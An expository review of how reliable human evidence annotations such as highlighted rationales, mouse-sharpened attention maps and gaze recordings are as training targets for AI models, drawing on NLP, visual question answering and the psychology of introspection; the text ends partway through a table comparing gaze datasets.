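# How reliable human judgments of relevant evidence are as training targets for AI models

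## What evidence annotations are and how models are trained on them

An evidence annotation is a person's record of which parts of an input, such as a text or a picture, matter for a judgment about it. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) showed annotators a film review that begins "one of the best films of the year" and ends with "a psychological masterpiece". The label is positive sentiment, and a reader who has to justify it will most likely mark "best" and "masterpiece" and skip the plot summary in between. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) asked people two questions about one photograph. People picked out the floor for "What type is the surface?" and the player and the racket for "Which game is being played?"

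Researchers collect such marks partly because a label gives a learning algorithm the right answer but no information about how to reach it. Most training sets contain several features that predict the label, and some of these, called shortcuts, predict it only in that set. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model of hospital readmission among pneumonia patients that learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma actually raises the risk, but hospitals had given patients with asthma better care, and the records reflected this. If people know which features a judgment should rest on and mark them well, their marks might steer a model away from shortcuts. That should improve its out-of-distribution accuracy, meaning its accuracy on data that differ systematically from the training data.

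### How people mark evidence

People usually annotate evidence in text by highlighting the words or passages that are their reason for a label. These highlights are called a rationale, and researchers mostly buy them from crowd workers. Chiang and Lee used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers saw a review with its correct sentiment and marked each word 1 if it supported that sentiment or 0 if it did not. They earned eight US cents a review, and three workers marked each one. The workers were justifying a label that someone else had supplied, which may be quite different from recalling what prompted their own judgment.

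The wording of the task changed the marks considerably. Some workers were told to mark a word only if removing it would lower their confidence in the sentiment, and they marked 21% of the words on average. Others first saw sample annotations made up of whole phrases, and they marked 45%. Workers agreed with one another most under the removal instruction. They agreed much less under vaguer instructions, even when they saw sample annotations.

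An instruction also determines how much evidence is enough, often without anyone noticing. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets with human rationales, distinguishes sufficient rationales, which contain enough evidence to support the label, from comprehensive ones, which contain all of it. If a review praises a film in five places and the annotator stops after marking two, the dataset lists the other three passages as irrelevant even though they are also evidence. Any training method that assumes the annotations are complete will treat those passages as irrelevant too.

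For images, the annotation is usually a human attention map, a grid of weights that shows where people clicked, sharpened or looked during a task. Das and colleagues showed workers a blurred photograph and had them use the mouse to sharpen the parts that would help them answer a question about it. For *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) built a game called ClickMe, in which the player paints over the parts of an object that matter most for recognising it. A neural network must identify the object from the painted parts alone, and the round ends when it succeeds or after seven seconds. Each pixel's weight in the final map reflects how often players painted it.

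Specialists more often draw regions. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) used masks that medical experts had drawn on scans and X-rays. A mask is binary, so each pixel is either inside the region or outside it.

Gaze differs from all of these because the person does not have to choose what to mark. An eye tracker records where the eyes come to rest while somebody performs a task or simply looks. Linsley and colleagues note that such recordings are hard and costly to make in large numbers, and researchers have often tracked mouse movements instead. A fixation shows where the eyes stopped, but not whether anything there affected the judgment.

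### From marks to a training signal

Training a model on these marks requires comparing them with an attribution, a computed score for how much each word or pixel influenced the model's output. Different ways of computing attributions can give different scores for the same prediction. Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if each input value changed very slightly. Perturbation methods delete or cover part of the input and record the effect on the output. Attention methods use the weights that a transformer, the network design behind current language models, gives to different words when combining information from them.

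Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, write the general training objective as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the adjustable weights of the network. The first part is the classification loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The second is the explanation loss. It compares the model's attribution for each training example with the evidence annotation and grows with the difference, which can be as simple a quantity as the average absolute gap per word. The number λ sets the exchange rate between the two, and at λ = 0 the whole thing reduces to ordinary training. Attention weights sum to one and highlights do not, so Ferreira and colleagues divide each highlight by the number of highlighted words. With four highlighted words,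 each gets a target of 0.25 and every other word a target of zero. (The four words thereby become equally important, although no annotator claimed they were.) Only training uses the marks. At test time the model receives the bare input.

Ross and colleagues supplied an early version for neural networks, the input-gradient penalty:

$$\sum_{n,k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

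They call the three terms "right answers", "right reasons" and "regular". The first is the usual classification loss, where *y* is 1 for the correct class *k* of example *n* and 0 for the others, and ŷ is the probability the model gives that class. The last keeps the network's weights small, a standard precaution against overfitting. The middle term is the explanation loss. *A* is 1 wherever a person has marked feature *d* of example *n* as irrelevant, and 0 elsewhere. The derivative measures how sharply the model's log probabilities respond to a small change in that feature. Any such sensitivity adds to the loss where *A* is 1, but where *A* is 0 the product is zero and the model can use the feature without penalty.

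*A* therefore marks what to ignore, and anyone who starts from highlights or masks of relevant regions has to invert them first, as Viviano and colleagues did. Ross and colleagues chose to mark irrelevant features because a model that is already sure of its answer often has small gradients even on the relevant ones, and nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, whereas the gradients on irrelevant features can go to zero. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) instead trained networks to match human maps directly. To make the maps and gradients comparable, they first had to rescale both to a common mean and spread, and they kept only the above-average parts.

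Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits, putting a small grey square in a random corner of every image. In the training images the shade of the square depended on the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images, because it had learned to rely on the shade. With *A* set to 1 over the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as the network achieves on clean digits.

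The mechanism works when the mask is correct. But the mask in this test came from the people who had planted the squares, so the test does not measure how reliable human judgment is. Most annotators mark what they believe matters and may not know that a shortcut exists. Ross and colleagues said they penalised the marked features softly, rather than deleting them, because human marks can be imprecise.

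Choosing λ₁ is also difficult. Researchers normally try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data, but held-out data from the same source contain the same shortcut, so a model that relies on it can still score well. Ross and colleagues advise raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are roughly equal. If λ₁ is much larger, the penalty far outweighs the classification loss and the model does no better than guessing.

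### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which different people mark the same evidence. For example, annotators A and B might each mark six words in a 20-word text, with four words in common.

| | B marks | B leaves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| A leaves | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 20 |

Overlap, or intersection over union, is the number of words A and B both marked divided by the number that at least one of them marked, which here is 4/8 = 0.50. Token F1 (a token is a word or a piece of one) is the harmonic mean of the share of A's words that B also marked and the share of B's words that A also marked. Both shares are 4/6 here, so F1 is 0.67. For a single pair of annotations, either measure can be calculated from the other, since F1 equals twice the overlap divided by one plus the overlap. F1 is the higher of the two when the annotations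 only partly overlap.

Neither measure allows for luck. Cohen's kappa does:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here *A*ₒ is the observed agreement and *A*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A and B agree on 16 of the 20 words, so *A*ₒ is 0.80. Two people who each marked 30% of the words at random would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 of them, so *A*ₑ is 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) show why the correction is needed with an example in which one label covers 95% of the items. Two people who labelled at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

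Kappa for highlights can also rise simply because the text is longer. If the same two sets of marks were in a text of 200 words, with 180 added words that nobody would mark, kappa would rise from 0.52 to 0.66 while the overlap stayed at 0.50. DeYoung and colleagues report kappas from 0.62 to 0.85 for the datasets in their benchmark, but the average text length in those datasets ranges from 16 tokens to several thousand, so ranking them by kappa would not mean much.

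Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same judgments were assigned to items at random. It works with any number of annotators, even when some skip items, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.49 for the rationales in an English hate-speech dataset and 0.62 for those in a Portuguese one.

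Researchers mostly use rank correlation to compare attention maps, which contain graded weights. Das and colleagues reduced every map to a grid of 14 by 14 cells, ranked the cells from most to least attended, and correlated the rankings of two maps. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Ranking discards differences in how concentrated the weights are, which are partly artifacts of the method. Maps that different people made for the same question correlated at 0.623 on average.

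Split-half reliability applies the same idea to pooled maps. The researcher randomly divides the annotators into two groups, averages the maps within each group, correlates the two averages, and repeats the procedure with new divisions. Fel and colleagues did this 1,000 times with ClickMe maps and found a mean correlation of 0.66. They then divided each network's correlation with the human maps by 0.66, and the highest result was 38%. Dividing by 0.66 treats agreement between people as a human ceiling, the highest score anyone could expect of a model.

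### What averaging can and cannot repair

Individual marks are noisy, and the obvious remedy is to average several people. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the benefit. If the marks of two single annotators correlate at *r*, the average of *n* annotators has reliability

$$r_n = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

With *r* = 0.5, three annotators give 0.75 and ten give 0.91. The formula assumes that annotators are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. It strictly applies only to ordinary correlations, but the agreement of 0.66 between two halves of the ClickMe players gives a rough estimate of about 0.80 for all of them together.

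Under the same assumptions, a model can exceed the human ceiling without picking up anything that people miss. When two annotators correlate at 0.5, noise in each one's judgments lowers the correlation. A model that captured exactly what they have in common would add no noise, so it would correlate with either of them at √0.5, or about 0.71.

Averaging marks from several annotators does not remove errors they all share. Artstein and Poesio write that coders "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". Suppose that 30% of the variation in one person's marks comes from real relevance, 20% from a habit common to all annotators and unrelated to relevance, and 50% from personal noise. Two annotators' marks then correlate at 0.50, because they share both the relevance and the habit. Averaging ten annotators' marks raises reliability to 0.91, but it raises the correlation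 with real relevance only from 0.55 to 0.74, and no number of annotators will take that correlation past 0.77.

In images, one such habit is favouring the centre. A synthetic map weighted entirely around the middle, made without using the picture or the question, correlated at 0.458 with the human maps collected by Das and colleagues. Fel and colleagues used the average of all ClickMe maps, which also leans towards the centre, as a baseline prediction for every image. Only 42 of their 84 networks matched people better than this baseline. Some of the lean is legitimate, because photographers put their subjects in the middle and people ask about those subjects, but agreement figures alone cannot separate that part from the rest.

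Random and systematic annotation errors affect training differently, as Reidsma and Carletta (2008) showed by simulation in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*. They generated 3,000 items with known true labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human coders, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items. They then tested it on the other 1,000, against both the corrupted labels and the true ones. When the errors were random, the network could still learn from labels with very low kappas, and it was more accurate against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. When the simulated coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its accuracy against the corrupted labels overstated its true accuracy. If the real relation between features and labels was weak, this could happen even at kappas above 0.8, which many in the field took as a guarantee of sound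 data. The simulation tested labels rather than marked evidence, but training with an explanation loss should work in much the same way, with random errors tending to cancel out over many examples and the model learning habits that annotators share.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that researchers had often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which in work on evidence annotations means how closely it matches what people marked. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. An explanation can have either without the other. In Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

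They also argue that human judgment should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Agreement with human marks can therefore measure only plausibility. A test of faithfulness has to change the model's input. DeYoung and colleagues remove the words identified in an explanation and measure how far the predicted probability falls. If it hardly changes, the model was probably not relying on those words.

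An explanation loss is designed to raise plausibility, so attributions that match human rationales more closely after training are no evidence of success. Ferreira and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier to match its top-layer attention to human rationales, and scored how well attributions ranked the highlighted words above the others. The score for top-layer attention rose from 35.6 to 78.6 out of 100. When they applied five other attribution methods to the same classifier, four of the scores moved by less than half a point and the fifth rose from 59.0 to 64.5. Training had apparently lowered the loss by changing the top layer, while the layers below kept using much the same words as before.

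Removal tests and comparisons between attribution methods depend on their own assumptions, and the results can differ by task and model. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had already suggested treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong about some inputs.

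### Control annotations

Higher accuracy on new data would be better evidence that human marks help than a more human-looking attribution, but it needs the right comparison. Ross and colleagues point out that a mask of all ones, which labels every feature irrelevant and so carries no information, can improve generalisation by itself because it makes the model less sensitive to small changes in the input. A model trained with human marks may therefore beat one trained without any explanation loss even if the marks didn't cause the improvement.

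Researchers can address this by keeping the explanation loss and replacing the human marks with control annotations. Random marks test whether any marks would work as well as human ones. Shuffled marks assign one image's map to another, which breaks the link with the particular image but preserves the typical size of the marked area and its tendency to be near the centre. Inverted marks train the model to focus on whatever people left unmarked. Researchers in visual question answering have trained models on random and inverted maps, and Muscato and colleagues include randomly chosen words among their targets.

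Three questions therefore apply to any dataset of evidence annotations. Do annotators agree more than they would from chance and a shared habit alone? Do they mark the features that predict the label, in new data as well as old? Does a model trained on their annotations perform better than the same model trained on control annotations?

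## How well people know what evidence they used

People naturally read a highlighted word as a report that the annotator gave the answer because of that word. Psychologists have tested such reports by changing one element of a situation, measuring whether people's judgments change, and then asking them what influenced them. The best-known results come from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked passers-by which of several garments laid out in a row was the best quality. In one study 378 people compared four nightgowns, and in another 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings.

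People favoured stockings on the right, choosing the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson remark that position on a table, unlike knit or sheerness, doesn't sound like a reason to prefer a pair of stockings.

Another of their experiments comes closer to highlighting. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read all of it. Others read it without a passage about the baby's messy crib, without a physical description of the baby, or without either. The cuts changed the emotional impact that readers reported by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the readers who had seen the crib passage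 said that it had increased the impact, and most of them would presumably have highlighted it. This is much the same removal test that DeYoung and colleagues apply to models, and here the readers' explanations failed it. (A removal test can miss a cause that has substitutes, though, and a scene in which a baby drowns has plenty of other upsetting detail.)

People can also remember a cue and still not report it as a cause of their answer. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later name, among other things, a detergent. The pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. When the experimenters suggested the pairs as a cause, about a third of the students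 agreed. For some answers, however, nobody reported an influence, and for one answer, more than twice as many students reported an influence as the pairs had probably affected.

These results don't give a general error rate. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. They also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

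### Where the reports come from

Nisbett and Wilson propose that when people are asked whether a factor influenced their judgment, they consider whether it would plausibly produce such a judgment, using beliefs they share with the people around them, rather than remembering how they reached it. If so, an observer who never made the judgment should give the same answers.

Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five factors: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it praised her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each factor had influenced each rating. Outsiders who saw no file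 estimated the same influences from one-line descriptions. The table gives the correlations across the five factors.

| Rating | Readers' reports with actual effects | Readers' reports with outsiders' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows academic credentials are supposed to count, but the outsiders were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose counting a report as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

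Each correlation is weak evidence because it rests on only five pairs of averages. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.14 over five points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Critics also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and a reanalysis of this experiment found clear evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them. The close match between readers and outsiders still suggests that much of what people report comes from shared beliefs, but it does not rule out that people also know something beyond those beliefs.

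### Stated weights and fitted weights

When one person judges many similar cases, it is possible to estimate what the judgments depend on and compare that with what the person says. The simplest model is a weighted sum:

$$y_i = b_0 + \sum_j b_j x_{ij} + e_i$$

Here *y* is the judge's rating of case *i*, *x* is the value of cue *j* in that case, *b* is the cue's fitted weight, and *e* is the part of the rating that the cues don't explain. If a cue has only two values, such as "rising" and "falling", its effect is the difference between the average ratings for the two values.

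Slovic's *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (1968) applied a version of this to two stockbrokers, adding terms for combinations of cues. Broker A chose the cues, which were the 11 facts about a company that he considered the minimum for a recommendation. Slovic used them to build 128 imaginary companies, balancing the cues so that their effects could be separated. Each broker rated every company on a nine-point scale, then divided 100 points among the cues according to how much he thought they had influenced him.

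Only six of the 11 cues had a statistically significant effect of their own on Broker A's ratings, although he had given an elaborate rationale for including every one. But the weights he said he used were extremely close to the weights fitted to his ratings. Broker B's stated weights were less accurate. The two men considered their approaches similar, but their ratings correlated at only 0.32.

How well Broker A knew the weight he gave each cue depends partly on how one measures importance. Slovic compared the stated weights with two indices, one based on the size of each cue's effect and the other on the share of variance it explained, which grows roughly with the square of the effect. If one cue moves the ratings by two points and another by one, the first index divides the importance 67 to 33 and the second divides it 80 to 20. Both brokers' stated weights matched the second index much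 less closely. Slovic took the better match as a reason to prefer the first index, assuming that experts should have some insight into their own weights. That is reasonable, but the match can't then also be independent evidence that they have this insight.

In 1972, Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman published a larger study of brokers, *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*. They describe it as an illustration of a method rather than a finished investigation because their sample was limited. Later writers have mostly cited it for the finding that brokers with more years in the business were less accurate in describing how they weighted information.

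A 1971 review of such studies by Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that every study allowing the comparison had found serious discrepancies between stated and actual weights. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that nearly all of the studies had found at least some correspondence, since they knew of almost no other evidence of accurate self-report. They attributed the correspondence to training, because brokers and clinical psychologists learn explicit rules about what should count and could probably state their weights before seeing any cases. To separate self-knowledge from knowledge of the rules, a researcher would have to collect the weights in advance, or ask a broker to estimate a colleague's weights and check whether they predicted the broker's own decisions as well as his stated weights did.

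### Signs that were not in the data

Training helps only if the rules are right. In the 1960s many clinical psychologists used the draw-a-person test, in which a clinician looks for signs of particular problems in a patient's drawing of a human figure. Clinicians reported, for example, that suspicious patients tended to draw peculiar eyes, although research had not found this connection.

Loren and Jean Chapman investigated why clinicians kept seeing a link between suspicion and peculiar eyes in patients' drawings. They showed untrained students a series of drawings, each labelled with symptoms of the patient who had supposedly made it. The Chapmans had assigned the symptoms themselves so that no feature of the drawings was correlated with any symptom. The students still reported much the same signs as clinicians had, including the peculiar eyes. They did so even when the Chapmans arranged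 the pairings so that the true relation ran the other way. The Chapmans called this illusory correlation and attributed it to the strong verbal association between suspicion and eyes. Nisbett and Wilson, drawing on the Chapmans' work, add that people can also miss a strong relation if they have no theory that would lead them to look for it.

This error is worse for evidence annotation than the one in the stocking study. A shopper who overlooks the effect of position omits a cause, but a clinician who circles the eyes marks a feature that predicts nothing. Other clinicians will circle the eyes too, and agreement would be high both among clinicians and between them and complete novices.

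### Finding the evidence without asking

In 2001 Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns published a method called Bubbles, which identifies the parts of an image that people use without asking them which parts they used. A viewer has to classify a face seen only through a few small, soft-edged windows placed at random. Some windows show finer detail than others. The computer adjusts the number of windows so that the viewer is right about 75% of the time. After many trials, the researcher takes the trials in which a given location was visible and calculates the proportion in which the viewer was right, repeating this for every location.

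Suppose the left eye is visible in 400 of 1,000 trials and the viewer gets 340 of those right, or 85%. In the other 600 trials, with the eye hidden, the viewer gets 410 right, or 68%. Because the eye's visibility was random, a gap this large means that seeing the eye helped. Gosselin and Schyns used the same faces for three tasks and found that the useful regions changed with the task. The mouth was especially informative for judging whether a face was expressive or neutral, while the eyes were more important for other judgments.

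A viewer's own account could differ from a Bubbles map. People might name the feature that caught their attention, or the one they believe distinguishes men from women, when their judgment depended on another part of the face. They are also unlikely to know whether they relied on fine detail or on a coarse pattern of light and dark, a difference that Bubbles can detect.

The map is also an incomplete record of what people use. It highlights the regions that make answers more accurate, so a feature that regularly misleads people will look unhelpful even if it strongly influences them. Researchers can look for such features by analysing which answer the viewer gave rather than whether it was right. Hiding most of a face may also push viewers towards parts they would ignore if they could see all of it. The method needs a great many trials, so it describes how people perform a task, whereas an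 annotation is supposed to give the evidence for one particular image. In Linsley and colleagues' ClickMe game, players choose which parts to reveal, so the maps reflect their beliefs about what is informative as well as what they see.

### Which reports hold up

Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) is the most influential reply to Nisbett and Wilson. They argue that people can reliably report information they are paying attention to, because it is in short-term memory while they use it. Reports become inaccurate when an experimenter asks for information that people never attended to and so have to infer. Someone who talks aloud while solving a problem reports their current thoughts. Someone asked "How did you do these tasks?" at the end of a long session has to piece together a general account from whatever comes to mind.

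Specific reports are better evidence than general ones. A person who says yes when asked whether they used subgoals may be guessing, but if they immediately describe a subgoal that fits the rest of their behaviour, they probably remember it. Practice makes reports less informative, because a task that has become automatic leaves few intermediate steps to notice. Ericsson and Simon say people may not attend even to where they are looking, and then have to work it out by observing themselves.

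Other critics have questioned whether position influenced the shoppers in the way Nisbett and Wilson assumed. In a 2014 review of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions, Ben Newell and David Shanks point out that a shopper may go along the row comparing each item with the best so far, and prefer the newer one when the two seem about equal. That shopper will tend to choose the rightmost pair, and can truthfully say that position was not the reason. Newell and Shanks argue that a fair test of awareness requires asking promptly about whatever drove the decision, in enough detail to detect partial knowledge. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptical interpretations of the stocking experiment are wrong about what introspection could be expected to reveal.

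These objections make it doubtful that the shoppers were ignorant of their own decision process, but they do less to support using the shoppers' reasons as data. The stockings were identical, so no pair had a better knit, although a shopper might have imagined a difference and acted on it.

The two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report accurately what influenced a judgment when the influence is noticeable, is a plausible cause and has few plausible rivals. They expect reports to get worse with delay. An annotator probably works under good conditions on all these counts when marking evidence while reading a short review that contains the word "masterpiece". Reports are much less trustworthy when the influence is order, context, the size of nearby objects or something that did not happen. Nisbett and Wilson think people seldom recognise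 the last kind as an influence. For example, a lukewarm review may seem negative mainly because it never praises the acting, but an annotator can't highlight missing praise.

### Cause, justification and theory

An annotator's marks can record the cues that caused the judgment, the evidence the annotator would use to justify it to someone else, or the annotator's theory of what ought to matter. Suppose a moderator decides that a post is hateful because they recognise the author's username. To justify the decision to a colleague, the moderator would quote the most offensive sentence, even if they read it only after making up their mind. Asked what should count, they might point to the words that identify the targeted group. All three answers are honest, and the instructions for a standard highlighting task do not specify which one to give, though giving annotators the label in advance largely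 rules out recording what caused the judgment.

Chenhao Tan's *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) is about this ambiguity in language datasets. Tan distinguishes evidence (the parts of an input that support a label), mechanism (what connects the evidence to the label) and procedures (instructions for carrying out a task). Highlights supply only the evidence. Tan also argues that explaining an answer can require a different and often deeper understanding than giving it. For instance, most people can tell at a glance that a face is familiar but can't say which features make it so. People who label accurately may therefore not give useful rationales.

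The true cause of a human judgment is not necessarily the best training target. If the aim is to imitate people, a model should presumably learn the cues they actually use, including the bad ones, and Bubbles or fitted weights are better sources for these than self-report. If the aim is accuracy on new data, a sound theory of what ought to matter would be a better target, even if the annotator did not follow it. A model of product quality, for example, should not copy people's preference for the right-hand end of the table. For that aim, much of the psychological evidence against self-report is irrelevant, and the Chapmans' work is the more serious worry because it concerns theories that are wrong about the world.

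Justifications can also change the judgments they are meant to explain. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from two tests of common sense, with the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. They had GPT-4o write one short argument for each answer and one against it, then collected 3,000 ratings from people who saw one or both arguments and judged how likely the answer was on a five-point scale. The arguments only pointed out circumstances that might hold and added no facts about the situation.

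An argument against a correct answer lowered its average rating by 1.39 points on one test and 1.08 on the other, compared with earlier ratings made without an argument. An argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by almost half a point. Arguments for correct answers also lowered their ratings, by 0.26 and 0.44 points, possibly because defending something obvious made people doubt it. Palta and colleagues did not ask anyone to mark evidence. But Nisbett and Wilson propose that people decide what counts as a reason by asking whether it seems a believable cause. If they are right, annotators who read a model's explanation before marking a text may partly be giving the model's own reasons back to it.

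## Where people look when they answer questions about images

In visual question answering, a person or a model gives a short answer to a question about a picture, such as "How many players are visible in the image?" The task suits research on evidence annotations because one picture can be used with several questions, and good annotations should change with the question. Das and colleagues built the first large collection of these annotations, VQA-HAT (short for "human attention"). About 800 workers on Mechanical Turk made maps for some 60,000 picture-question pairs.

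### How the interface shapes the map

Workers used the mouse to sharpen blurred pictures that still conveyed the general scene. Each rub over a spot made it a little clearer, and the finished map shows how much each spot was sharpened. Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task before settling on one.

In the simplest version, workers saw only the blurred picture and the question, and typed an answer. They tended to sharpen large areas lightly while searching, and they often stopped too soon. A worker counting players might uncover two, answer "2" and never find the third. Another version also gave workers the correct answer and told them to sharpen only as much as someone else would need to answer the question. Workers who knew there were three players kept going until they had found them all. The last version also showed workers the original sharp picture. They had to imagine what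 a person without it would need, and Das and colleagues judged the task counterintuitive, although the extra information should in principle have produced the best maps.

They then asked new people to answer the questions from the partly sharpened pictures.

| What workers saw while marking | Accuracy of people answering from the result |
|---|---|
| Blurred picture, question | 75.2% |
| Blurred picture, question, answer | 78.7% |
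| Blurred picture, original picture, question, answer | 71.2% |
| No marking: people answered from the full picture | 80.0% |

When workers could see the answer while marking an image, the regions they marked contained nearly everything other people needed to answer the question. Showing workers the original image as well lowered those people's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, so what workers could see had a large effect on the evidence they marked. Das and colleagues collected the full dataset by showing workers the answer but not the original image.

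The test has gaps. A worker who sharpened the whole picture would have scored 80%, and only the instruction to sharpen sparingly and the wish to finish quickly discouraged this. Das and colleagues also didn't report accuracy for the fully blurred picture, so it is hard to tell how much the sharpening helped. Finally, workers didn't need to sharpen evidence they could already make out through the blur. The blurred picture may be enough to show whether a scene is indoors, for example, and the map will then leave out most of the evidence for the answer.

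Even in the best-scoring version, the workers already had the answer and were marking the image to help someone else, so their maps are justifications of the answer rather than records of how somebody worked it out. The plainest version came closer to recording a search, but its maps were less useful to other people.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *HumanVQA* that people answered 81.0% of questions correctly when they read the question first and then looked at the picture for as long as they liked, but 66.9% when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds before the question. They also agreed with one another most in the first condition.

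### Agreement and the pull of the centre

Different workers' maps for the same question correlated at 0.623 on average. The attention weights of two networks of the time, a stacked attention network (SAN) and a hierarchical co-attention network (HieCoAtt), correlated with human maps at only about 0.25 to 0.26. A saliency model, which predicts where people look when they view a picture freely for three seconds, correlated with human maps at 0.497. This was about twice the correlation for the two networks, even though they were answering the question and the saliency model never receives it.

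Most of the saliency model's success comes from the middle of the picture. The plain central blob that correlated at 0.458 with human maps correlated at 0.877 with the saliency maps. Two maps that both lean towards the centre will agree to some extent even if they have nothing else in common. Partial correlation estimates what remains once that shared component is gone:

$$r_{12\cdot c} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1c}\,r_{2c}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1c}^2)(1-r_{2c}^2)}}$$

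Here *r*₁₂ is the correlation between two maps, and *r*₁c and *r*₂c are their correlations with the blob. The formula gives (0.623 − 0.458²)/(1 − 0.458²), or roughly 0.52, for two people, and roughly 0.22 for a person and the saliency model. Both figures are approximate because the formula applies to one set of measurements and these inputs are averages over many pictures. The correction also removes any agreement that arises because the evidence really was in the middle. Still, it leaves most of the agreement between people, but removes more than half of the agreement between people and the saliency model.

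Das and colleagues instead discarded every human map that correlated positively with the blob and rescored the models on the rest.

| Source of the map | Correlation, all human maps | Correlation, centre-leaning maps removed |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| SAN | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| HieCoAtt, word level | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| HieCoAtt, phrase level | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| HieCoAtt, question level | 0.264 | 0.114 |

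When only the human maps that avoid the centre were kept, the saliency model fell from first place to last, and the question-level map came first. But this remedy overcorrects, because any map that favours the centre is bound to do badly on the maps that remain. All the scores are also close to zero, and there is no figure for agreement between people on the reduced set. The reversal is good evidence that the saliency model had led because it favoured the centre, but weak evidence that the other models had picked out the same regions as people.

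A model can exceed the 0.623 correlation between workers. In *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* (2017), Qiao, Dong and Xu trained a network to predict VQA-HAT maps, and its predictions correlated with human maps at 0.668. By the earlier reasoning about noisy annotators, a model that captured exactly what workers have in common would reach about √0.623, or 0.79. Researchers still use the dataset to evaluate much newer models. The evaluation in *GLIMPSE* (2025), a method for explaining vision-language models, averages the maps of at least three workers for each question, which should raise the reliability of the human maps to about 0.83 by the Spearman–Brown formula.

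### Mouse maps and eye movements

Sharpening is slow and deliberate, and the parts of a picture people sharpen may differ from the parts they would have looked at. To find out, Sood, Kögel and colleagues (2021), in *VQA-MHUG*, recorded the eye movements of 49 people who read a question and then looked at the picture for as long as they wanted. The dataset covers 3,990 question-picture pairs, each viewed by three people. They then compared the gaze maps with one another and with three other collections, using the pictures each collection shared with theirs.

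| Maps compared with VQA-MHUG gaze | Method | Correlation with VQA-MHUG | Correlation with a central blob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other VQA-MHUG participants | Eye tracking | 0.769 | 0.473 |
| AiR-D | Eye tracking | 0.710 | 0.523 |
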